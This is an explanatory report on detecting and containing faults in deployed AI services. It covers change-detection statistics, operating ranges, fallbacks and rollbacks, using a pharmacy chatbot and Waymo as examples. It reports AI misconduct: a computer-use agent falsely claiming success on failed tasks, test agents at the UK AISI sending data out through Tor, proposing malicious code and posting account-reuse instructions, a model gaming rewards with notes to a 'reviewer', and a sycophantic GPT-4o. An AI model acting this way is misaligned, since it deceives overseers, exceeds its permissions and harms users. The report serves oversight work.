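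The guarantee behind ln(γ) is very cautious. In this example, false alarms would average about one per 400 million requests. By simulating normal traffic, the pharmacy could find that a threshold of about 7.8 is enough to keep the average to one false alarm per million requests. Detection would then take about 1,800 requests.

If the pharmacy scores every request, one false alarm per million requests means one every 20 days on average. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so this alarm has about a 30% chance of going off falsely in its first week.

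### Faults that affect few requests

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic's router misdirected at first, and raises the failure rate among them from 5% to 25%. (These failure rates are invented.) The overall rate barely moves:

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 25% = 5.16%

D is now about 0.000027, so a monitor of the overall rate needs about 500,000 scored requests, or more than ten days of the pharmacy's traffic. Even with a threshold set by simulation, it would need about 90,000 requests.

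If the pharmacy monitors the affected servers separately, D is 0.225 and detection takes about 60 requests. Those servers handle only 400 requests a day, so 60 requests take just under four hours.

Many real faults are concentrated like this. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. About 96% affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model, which Ranganathan and colleagues take as a sign of effective containment. But an average over all endpoints would have diluted the evidence of most of these incidents.

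Splitting the traffic increases the risk of false alarms, because the operator runs many tests at once and each can give one. Suppose the pharmacy has 125 groups of servers with 400 requests a day each. If the operator allowed each group's monitor one false alarm every 20 days, it would get about six a day in total. To keep the total at one every 20 days, the operator can allow each monitor only one every 2,500 days, which is one per million of that monitor's requests. The calculation above used this stricter limit. With the looser limit, detection would have taken about 40 requests instead of 60, so the stricter limit delays detection by a little over an hour.

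The pharmacy may also want to split the same traffic by topic, language, model version and so on. With ten such splits, keeping the total number of false alarms constant would raise the delay to about 72 requests. The extra delay is modest, and the splits make it possible to find faults that would otherwise take days to detect. But every group needs its own baseline, and a fault that affects everyone takes longer to detect in a small group's traffic. If failures rose from 1% to 2% across the whole service, one group's monitor would take almost nine days to detect the change, compared with 102 minutes for the overall monitor, so the pharmacy should run both the group monitors and the overall one.

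### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the operator knows the normal failure rate, that requests fail independently, and that the scores are accurate. All three assumptions are doubtful for a language model.

If the pharmacy assumes the normal failure rate is 1% when it is 1.5%, the sum tends to climb even without a fault. A threshold of 13.8 would then produce about three false alarms a day. The normal rate can also change, for instance when people ask different questions during hay fever season. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model service with its own recent past.

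A monitor that keeps adjusting its baseline can come to treat a fault as normal and fail to flag it. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports an example with AI models that control simulated robots. When the researchers updated the alarm threshold after every attempt at a task, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failing attempts. When they updated it only after successful attempts, the monitor flagged 94.1%, with 8.2% false alarms. The second method requires knowing which attempts succeeded, which the pharmacy often learns late or never. Its false alarms also reached 19% to 37% when several changes combined and failures became frequent.

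Failures also tend to come in clusters, because a customer who gets a useless answer may ask again. If failures arrived in batches of five while the overall rate stayed at 1%, four batches close together would reach the threshold, and the pharmacy would get about two false alarms a day. It could count each customer only once, or set the threshold by replaying old logs in their original order. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the more general approach of looking for changes in how each result depends on those before it. This is harder because the operator needs a model of how results normally follow one another.

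Inaccurate scores mainly delay detection. When wrong answers rise from 1% to 2%, the share that the error-prone judge in Lee and colleagues' illustration marks as wrong rises only from 10.6% to 11.2%. Detection then takes about 74,000 requests instead of 3,500, or a day and a half instead of 102 minutes. For small changes, a better judge can therefore help far more than a lower threshold.

The judge can also deteriorate without triggering the alarm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of a medical note-taking system that starts omitting follow-up instructions while its judge's scores hold steady. It proposes that clinicians check a random sample of notes and that the operator run CUSUM on how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. An alarm would not show whether the judge, the system or the mix of patients had changed, so people would have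 to review all three.

### Methods that need fewer assumptions

Several methods from 2026 do not require the failure rate before or after the fault to be known. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each new score will rank high or low in a fixed reference sample from normal operation. The method reduces the winnings to allow for errors in that sample. If the reduction is large enough, no bet is favourable while the system stays normal, and an alarm that goes off when the gambler reaches 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long it runs.

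This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's, which limits how often false alarms occur on average but still allows one to occur eventually with certainty. The stronger guarantee slows detection because the alarm must require stronger evidence as time passes. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this slowdown, but that the delay need only grow with the logarithm of the time before the fault.

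They tested the method on an image classifier, using its uncertainty about each image as the score. After 8,000 normal images, they fed it corrupted ones. Their monitor typically needed 51 of these to raise the alarm, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method. This speed is useful for a service that runs well for months before a fault. However, the monitor detects a change in the scores, which may not mean worse answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that changes in the data do not always affect a model's performance. Answers can also get worse without a change in the data. The swapped doses left the customers' questions unchanged, so a monitor of those questions would not have detected the error.

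In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) describe a method that learns what is normal from the stream of requests itself, so it needs no separate reference sample. They prove that in the long run it can match the delay of ln(γ) ÷ D. In some cases, the delay of older methods of this kind grows with the square root of γ. If γ increases from 10,000 to a million, the square root grows tenfold but the logarithm grows by only half. Their result applies to faults that begin after a long normal period. If a fault begins soon after launch, the method has little normal behaviour to learn from and may learn to treat the fault as normal.

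Another difficulty is that people have checked too few answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from another model. The human labels correct the other model's bias, so the limit on false alarms holds even if that model is poor. In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and each step provided one question with a true label and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when the monitor used only the true labels. When GPT-4.1 provided the extra labels, the alarm came at about step 450.

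The gain is modest, and the alarm was still at least 170 steps late, partly because the monitor tracks the average error since launch. A fault that began after a year of good service would take a long time to raise that average noticeably.

Operators can use existing software for some of this. The software in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes betting monitors that restart regularly to react faster to late faults. But the guarantees of Liu, Bhattacharyya, Zhang and their colleagues all assume independent data, so a customer who repeats a question five times can mislead these monitors too.

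### How many alarms people can handle

False alarms delay work on real incidents, according to Chen and colleagues, who found a higher share of them in Microsoft's generative AI services than in its other services. They can also cause alert fatigue, in which engineers get so many useless alarms that they stop taking them seriously.

False alarms are a bigger problem when real faults are rare. If the pharmacy has one real fault a month and one false alarm every 20 days, 40% of its alarms are real, assuming it catches every fault. If each of its 125 server groups gave a false alarm every 20 days, and there was still only one real fault a month, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. An engineer who ignored every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every fault.

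The operator can reduce this problem by letting a weak alarm start an automatic check instead of waking someone. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar with an AI agent that operates a computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks but claimed success on 64 of those. A CUSUM alarm that tracked the agent's visible behaviour caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the task ended, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. When alarms brought in a stronger model, the average score rose from 82.9 to 86.8.

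That alarm missed more than half of the failures, but it was still worth having because a false alarm used only some extra computing. Similarly, a low threshold at the pharmacy could trigger an immediate run of the 50 fixed dosing questions, and wrong answers would alert an engineer. The pharmacy would still need a higher threshold that alerts the engineer directly, since the fixed questions may not cover the fault.

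### A legal limit of five seconds

Few rules set a time limit for raising an alarm. One exception is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) on algorithmic trading, in which computer programs place orders on financial markets. Article 16 requires trading firms to monitor this activity in real time and to generate alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event." The published version, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, has the same wording. According to the companion regulation for trading venues on EUR-Lex, alerts must be this close to instantaneous to be effective.

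The law firm Linklaters notes in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* that the regulation does not specifically address AI. A trading firm that uses AI still has to comply with it. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), also touched on AI in a February briefing for national supervisors.

The five seconds run from "the relevant event", which may not be when the fault began. This suits events a computer can recognise at once, such as an order that breaks a limit or a price movement that halts trading. A decline in answer quality usually has no such event, and the evidence for it has to accumulate. An operator using the guaranteed threshold for one false alarm per million would have to score about 700 requests a second to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 2% within five seconds.

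## Operating ranges and out-of-range inputs and outputs

When an operator has written down a limit that a single request can break, an alarm can go off at that request without waiting for more evidence. For example, the pharmacy could list the permitted doses of each medicine by age and block any answer that departs from the list. Such limits are one part of a written operating range. NIST suggests that operators define the conditions under which they validate a system, watch for use outside those conditions, and log the input and the system's configuration whenever someone attempts such use.

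### Writing the range down

Regulators require manufacturers of driverless cars to define the cars' operating range in detail. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls this range the operational design domain. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the domain as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including the surroundings, the time of day and the kind of road. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must also list the conditions in which the car cannot drive reliably and describe how the car reacts to them.

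Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a very broad operating range. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the version that the DMV approved in November 2025. It includes every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* describes an earlier version, which was limited to roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour.

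The table compares Waymo's operating range with one the pharmacy might write for its assistant and with what the developer of a general chatbot could write.

| Part of the range | Waymo's cars in California | The pharmacy's assistant | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any road in the approved area | Questions in English about medicines the pharmacy sells | Any text, often images and files too |
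| Environment | All hours, rain and fog, no widespread snow or ice | Search tool working, leaflets up to date | Any program or website that connects to it |
| Users | No unaccompanied minors (as of January 2026) | Adult customers | Almost anyone |
| Tasks | Carrying passengers and goods | Explaining leaflets, not diagnosing | Whatever users ask for |
| Load | No limit stated | Up to 100 questions a minute | The vendor's cap on requests |
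| Limits on outputs | Traffic law | Doses must match the confirmed list | Bans on some content, no general test of a right answer |

The chatbot's column is nearly useless as an operating range. Its developer can forbid certain uses, but that does not show the model works acceptably in all the others, and nobody can test every task users might invent. A company that builds a service on a general model can set a more useful range by permitting only a few tasks and testing those, as the pharmacy does.

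Even a car's operating range can be too coarse. "All rain" covers both a drizzle and a storm that floods the streets. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during such a storm after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

A system also may not have worked acceptably in all the conditions it was designed for. Freeways were in Waymo's approved range, but the California DMV barred its driverless cars from using them starting 11 November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure, and that another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. Restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and no car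 crashed at the closure, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Even so, the approved range was wider than the evidence supported.

### Three out-of-range rates

NIST includes "out-of-range performance" in its list of safety statistics without giving a formula. The phrase could refer to an unfamiliar input, an output that breaks a stated limit, or performance below an agreed level. Each needs its own denominator:

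unfamiliar-input rate = inputs outside the listed conditions, or unlike those in the tests ÷ all inputs received

output-violation rate = outputs that break at least one stated limit ÷ all outputs checked

time below level = minutes with performance below the agreed level ÷ all minutes in operation

The pharmacy could truthfully publish any of these three figures as its out-of-range rate, but the morning of the swapped doses affected them very differently. Customers asked ordinary questions, so the incident added nothing to the unfamiliar-input rate. The 400 wrong answers were 0.8% of the day's 50,000 answers. The service was below its promised level for 300 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 21%.

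These measurements also depend on what the operator counts. If the pharmacy leaves refused questions out of both the numerator and the denominator, a stricter input filter will make its customers' questions look more ordinary. Checking answers before the output filter measures how often the model breaks a limit, while checking them afterwards measures how often customers see an answer that does. Time below level gives a quiet minute at night the same weight as a busy one at noon, so an operator may prefer to measure the share of requests it served below the agreed level.

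### Checking inputs and outputs

The simplest checks are explicit rules. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) adapted them from programming, where an assertion is a condition that should always hold. Their "model assertions" are functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and indicate a possible error. One flags an object in a video if its class changes rapidly, for instance from car to truck and back. Each label may be plausible on its own, and the model may be confident in it, but the sequence cannot be right. In tests on video, lidar and ECG data, Kang and colleagues found that assertions could catch confident errors that monitoring the model's uncertainty would miss.

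A rule catches only the faults somebody anticipated, and it can block correct answers. For example, the pharmacy's list would stop the assistant from confirming an unusual dose that a doctor had prescribed. Many teams have not written such rules. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of practitioners, found that some teams had coded valid ranges for inputs and outputs. But in five of seven sessions, participants described knowledge that remained in people's heads, so they learned of faults when an expert noticed something odd or through "an angry phone call". Some practitioners also considered a model correct if its predictions matched a known overall share, such as 10% positive cases, though a model could pass that check while labelling the wrong cases positive.

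For unfamiliar inputs, operators can use a distance score. A model first turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which questions with similar meanings should lie close together. The monitor then finds, say, the ten nearest questions from the tests and averages their distances:

distance score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) ÷ 10

A density score is similar, but it estimates how common inputs near the new one are. In both cases the operator has to choose a cutoff. If the pharmacy sets it so that 1% of ordinary questions exceed it, the monitor will flag about 500 ordinary questions a day. The share of unfamiliar questions it will miss is much harder to predict, because it depends on what people ask.

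An uncertainty estimate looks at the model's answer instead. If a classifier gives each possible answer i a probability pᵢ, a common measure is the entropy:

H = −(p₁ × ln(p₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂) + …)

H is 1.39 if four possible answers are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. For a chatbot, the probabilities of individual words can mislead, since they may be spread across different wordings of the same dose. The pharmacy could instead have the assistant answer a question five times and check whether the doses agree. They would have agreed on the morning of the swapped doses, because each answer would have come from the same corrupted leaflet.

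Recent monitors differ greatly in how often they miss failures and raise false alarms. Kumar and colleagues' alarm missed more than half of an agent's failures. The better robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* missed few, but it raised far more false alarms when several changes combined. This is a problem because operators need such a monitor most when conditions have changed. Liu and colleagues' betting method needs dozens of inputs to recognise a change, so it can't help an operator decide whether to answer one customer.

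Misses and false alarms also distort the out-of-range rate. Suppose 1% of the pharmacy's questions are unfamiliar, and a check flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 475 unfamiliar questions a day and 2,475 ordinary ones. The dashboard shows a rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and only 16% of the flagged questions are unfamiliar.

### Why an unfamiliar input can go well

An input is unfamiliar if it differs from those the operator has tested, but the model may still have learned enough to handle it. A customer who writes in Welsh is outside the pharmacy's range, but the assistant might well answer perfectly. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, an unusual number of traffic lights went dark, yet Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day.

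A system can fail on a familiar input for several reasons. The fault may be in another part of the system, as with the corrupted leaflets. The model may have learned a mistake from common training examples. Or the embedding may ignore an important detail, so that a question about 5 millilitres of syrup has almost the same embedding as one about 50 millilitres.

An input check therefore cannot replace an output check. If the pharmacy refuses every unfamiliar question, it turns away people the assistant could have helped, and it still gives wrong doses in reply to familiar ones. When a question is flagged as unfamiliar, the pharmacy would do better to require stronger evidence for the answer, such as a match with the list of permitted doses, and to send the question to a pharmacist if it finds none.

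### Switching to a fallback

A broken rule, a high distance score, a failed component or a person's decision can trigger a switch to a fallback. The operator needs to decide in advance what happens next. NIST's suggestions include having a person review the action, warning users that the system is outside its valid limits, and tracking how far an error may have spread. In California, a manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument that its cars are acceptably safe) must describe what makes a car call for remote help and how quickly staff answer.

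The system then hands over to a person or to something simpler. The pharmacy's assistant might show the relevant passage of a confirmed leaflet without rewording it, or pass the customer to a pharmacist. For driverless cars, the DMV distinguishes between a remote driver, who steers and brakes, and a remote assistant, who gives information or advice. Waymo uses remote assistants, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer specific requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and that the driving software can reject their advice. A message between a car and staff typically takes about 150 milliseconds if the staff are in the United States and 250 milliseconds if they are abroad.

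A car's ability to reject advice is meant to protect against a remote assistant's mistakes. Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies it questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven disclosed how often assistants step in. The public therefore cannot compare the companies' handover rates.

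If help does not come or is not enough, the system needs a safe stop. The DMV calls this a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car stops. The deployment rules ask manufacturers to describe how a failing car moves away from traffic, but only "to the extent practicable". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants a minimum standard, and argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation if it waits for help by pausing in a live lane in a way a human driver would not. That seems right, since a stopped car can endanger people in an ambulance behind it even if its own passengers are safe. A chatbot has a milder version of this problem, because a parent with a feverish child may be worse off with no answer than with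 a cautious one.

The condition for returning to service should be stricter than the one for leaving it. If the pharmacy switched to its fallback at a failure rate of 4% and switched back at 3.9%, the assistant could go in and out of service all afternoon. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Waymo's message to riders during the November 2026 storm made the return depend on both better roads and a clear forecast. Waymo can't decide alone when to return to the freeways, because the DMV will keep its restriction until the company demonstrates effective corrective action.

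### When many units need help at once

A fallback that works for a few requests can fail when many arrive at once. During the swapped-dose incident, the assistant told customers to call the pharmacist. Suppose five customers called each minute, five pharmacists were on duty, and each call took two minutes. The pharmacists could answer 2.5 calls a minute, so the queue would grow by 2.5 callers a minute. After an hour, 150 people would be waiting, and the next caller would be on hold for an hour. On a normal day with one call a minute, the same pharmacists would be idle more than half the time.

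Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all the cars were on the road, each could get an average of 1.4 minutes of help per hour (70 × 60 ÷ 3,000). This is plenty if cars need help rarely and at different times, but a shared cause can make hundreds of them need it at once.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's range did not exclude this, and its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as drivers should. Sometimes, however, a car first sends a request for an assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits until someone answers. In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

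| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail, but the cars have no notable problems with them |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have power cuts |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

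Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is for stops, and the cars averaged almost two each. Dividing 1,593 by the 7,000 dark lights would not give a failure rate, because some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and a car that stopped at a dark light may have crossed it later. A rate per hour of driving would be more useful, but Waymo did not give the hours.

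In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the rest, which numbered 63 according to SFCTA. The 96% is a limited measure of disruption because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one, and Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic. SFCTA reports that one ambulance lost 40 minutes and that Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

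The line that emergency workers use to reach Waymo was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one emergency worker waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answer matters, because a car stuck behind another still cannot move after an assistant helps it.

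The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. The distinction is useful because the cars mostly recognised the dark lights, but the software and the staffing had to work together. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment. An unnecessary request takes a few seconds of an assistant's time when the fleet is small, but when hundreds of cars are in the same power cut, unnecessary requests delay the answers to necessary ones.

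Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which suggests that it had no adequate one that evening. It can also mark a region as having a power cut. A company director told the city in March that cars in a marked region do not have to ask for confirmation at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes much of the load when assistants are busiest, but it also removes a human check. Its safety depends on how often those checks had prevented a bad decision, which Waymo has not published.

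The DMV's new rules, which date from April 2026 (California Assembly Transportation Committee, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026), address the overload more directly. Since July, manufacturers have had to certify that staff will answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. They must also order their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message. The limit covers only how quickly they issue the order, and a car that is boxed in cannot obey it. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* notes that the DMV can also restrict the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

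A fix for dark traffic lights does not help when something else stops many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. A load limit in the written operating range would cover more such cases. For example, Waymo could work out how many cars its assistants and towing crews can help if all of those cars stop within the same half hour, and keep no more than that number in any one district.

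## Containing a fault before repairing it

An alarm is only a sign that something may be wrong. Before anyone can contain the fault, somebody has to decide whether it is real, how bad it is and who can act. Engineers call this triage, a term from emergency medicine. On the morning of the swapped doses, triage took up most of the 13 minutes between the alarm and the first action to contain the fault.

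### Triage

The engineer on call first confirms the alarm by comparing a few of the flagged answers with a leaflet she trusts. She then rates the severity, which depends on how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone, how many people are receiving one, and whether the harm is reversible. A wrong dose for a small child gets the top rating even if few customers have seen it. In a severe incident, one person should make the decisions while others investigate. Otherwise two engineers may reverse different changes at once and be unable to tell which one had caused the fault.

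The next step is to find the responsible team, in this case the people who maintain the leaflet database. The engineer can contain the fault without waiting for them, by sending dosing questions to a pharmacist. The pharmacy can also warn the affected customers before anybody knows the cause.

It is sometimes better to contain a suspected fault before confirming it. Suppose 40% of the pharmacy's alarms are real, as in the earlier example, confirmation takes ten minutes, and five customers a minute ask about doses. Waiting for confirmation would give an average of 20 customers per alarm a wrong dose (0.4 × 50), while switching to the pharmacist at once would cause an average of 30 unnecessary phone calls (0.6 × 50). The phone calls clearly do less harm. For a film recommender, the operator would do better to confirm the alarm first.

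People can also dismiss a real alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automatic monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false positives. As a result, the flawed tasks stayed in use longer, and Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes an example of triage in its *Incident Report* (2026). In one of its tests, AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, had internet access while they worked on a hacking challenge. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and found that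 it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alarm, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

AISI stopped everything after finding one bad run, which was the right decision because its later review of all 122 runs found unsanctioned actions in nine others. Detection was much slower than containment. The activity began on 25 July, up to three days before the alarm, and AISI caught it through general security monitoring because it had no monitor for watching the test in real time.

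### When several organisations hold the controls

AISI could stop its own agents, but it needed help to deal with what they had already done. One agent had posted public messages on the developer platform GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove this material and notify the users the agents had contacted. It is also investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, which developed the models involved.

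A pharmacy that runs its assistant on a rented model can change its own prompt, search tool and filter, send customers to a pharmacist, or switch the assistant off. Only the vendor can repair the model or move requests away from a faulty group of servers. If a vendor's update makes the answers worse, the pharmacy can switch to an older version that the vendor still offers or to another model it has already tested.

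The pharmacy should not wait for the vendor to agree that there is a fault. Its fallback works whatever the cause, and it knows better than the vendor what a wrong dose can do. It may also have to pay for the harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Before an incident, the pharmacy and its vendor need to agree whom to call at night, which logs the vendor will share and how long old versions will stay available.

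### Choosing a containment action

The table compares the main options for a service like the pharmacy's. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Action | Speed | Side effects | Going back to normal | Would it have stopped the wrong doses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a release | Minutes to a day | Removes the release's improvements too | Needs a new, tested release | Yes, if it restores the old leaflets |
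| Restore an earlier prompt | Minutes | May bring back problems that the new prompt solved | One setting | No |
| Restore an earlier model | Minutes to a day | Prompts and tools may no longer suit the model | Another gradual rollout | No |
| Reroute traffic | Minutes | Puts more load on the remaining servers | One setting, after tests of the repaired servers | No, every server used the same leaflets |
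| Disable a tool | Minutes | The assistant may answer from memory instead | One setting | Only if the assistant also stops giving doses |
| Limit use | Minutes | Some customers get no help | One setting | Yes, by blocking dosing questions |
| Switch to a person | Minutes, if staff are free | Queues | Gradual, as the queue clears | Yes |
| Stop the service | Minutes | Everyone loses the service | Gradual, since many customers may return at once | Yes |

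Disabling a tool carries a risk that is easy to miss. If the pharmacy switched off only the leaflet search, the assistant might keep quoting doses from its training data, with no retrieved leaflet to check them against. Rerouting requests works well for a fault in one group of servers but doesn't help when every group shares the cause.

While the cause is unknown, the best first step is usually one that the operator can reverse quickly and that works for many possible causes. Blocking all dosing questions meets both conditions. The operator can then replace it with a narrower measure, such as blocking only questions about the affected painkillers.

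### Undoing a change before finding the cause

Operators often undo the latest change before they know what went wrong. If the service worked yesterday and somebody has changed it since, the change is a likely cause. Restoring the old version also takes a fairly predictable time, while finding the cause may not. Anthropic, for example, needed more than a week to find the cause of the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. If the fault disappears after the change is undone, it probably depended on that change. Engineers should save the logs and a copy of the faulty version first, because undoing the change may destroy what they need for the diagnosis.

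Reversing a recent change doesn't help if the fault lies elsewhere. On the morning of the swapped doses, an engineer who restored last week's prompt would have lost time and fixed nothing. When several faults begin at different times, reversing only the newest change leaves the others in place. If Anthropic had undone only its server change of 29 August 2025, the older routing bug would presumably have gone on misdirecting about 0.8% of requests. Claude Code also had several faults that began at different times in 2026.

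Sometimes the old version no longer works, for instance because the new one has stored data in a format that the old one cannot read. A fault can also return if its cause remains. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training of its model Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards, for example by adding notes addressed to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. The company returned to a copy saved before the model had learned to do this. It also changed the training tasks, since the original ones could have taught the model the same habit again.

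### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
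| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version, and paying users are due to get it later that day |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the order in which users got the old version back (reported in The Decoder, 2025).

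If the onset was the start of the release, detection took about three days. Response took less than a day, because OpenAI changed the prompt on the same Sunday it recognised the problem. OpenAI described this change as a way to reduce much of the harm quickly, so full containment came only with the restored version, about five days after the onset. OpenAI gives no times of day, so these figures could be off by several hours.

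The prompt change was fast but only partly fixed the problem. Restoring the earlier model removed the behaviour that the update had introduced, but OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI did all this before it understood the cause. On 2 May, its explanation was still only an "early assessment". The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they may have weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Engineers could undo all the changes without working out which one was to blame. But this also removed any improvements from the update, which was meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

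OpenAI could have avoided the incident by holding the update back. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

The company also informed users late. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model "overly flattering or agreeable" and acknowledged that this could cause distress. Only the longer explanation added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Neither explanation mentions any attempt to contact people who might have acted on such advice, although ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

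### Agents that act within seconds

Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts on its own mistakes. Restoring the previous model does not recover a file the agent deleted, so containment has to begin before the agent acts.

Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant order repeat prescriptions and write to doctors. The simplest protection is to limit the assistant's permissions, so that it can add orders but not delete records, and can place no more than 20 orders an hour. For riskier steps, such as ordering a strong painkiller, the software can pause until a pharmacist approves. Approvals take time, and a pharmacist who has to approve hundreds of harmless orders may stop reading them, so the pharmacy should require approval only for the few steps that could do serious harm.

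Saved states help with mistakes inside the pharmacy's own systems. If the software copies the order database before each batch, engineers can restore that copy after a mistake, though they would lose any valid orders placed since. Outside those systems, the pharmacy needs a second action to reverse the first. It can cancel an order until the parcel leaves, so holding each order for ten minutes would give a monitor time to detect a mistake. After sending a message to a doctor, the pharmacy can only send a correction.

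### AIR's tests of automatic incident response

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested whether agents can contain and repair their own incidents. They released the study in February 2026. AIR is software that checks an agent's work after each relevant use of a tool, following rules written in plain language. One rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code:

1. AIR has the agent check whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder.
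2. If so, the agent deletes the copy, checks that no other sensitive files are exposed, and ends its original task.
3. The agent then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future, before it can carry them out. Xiao and colleagues call this step eradication.

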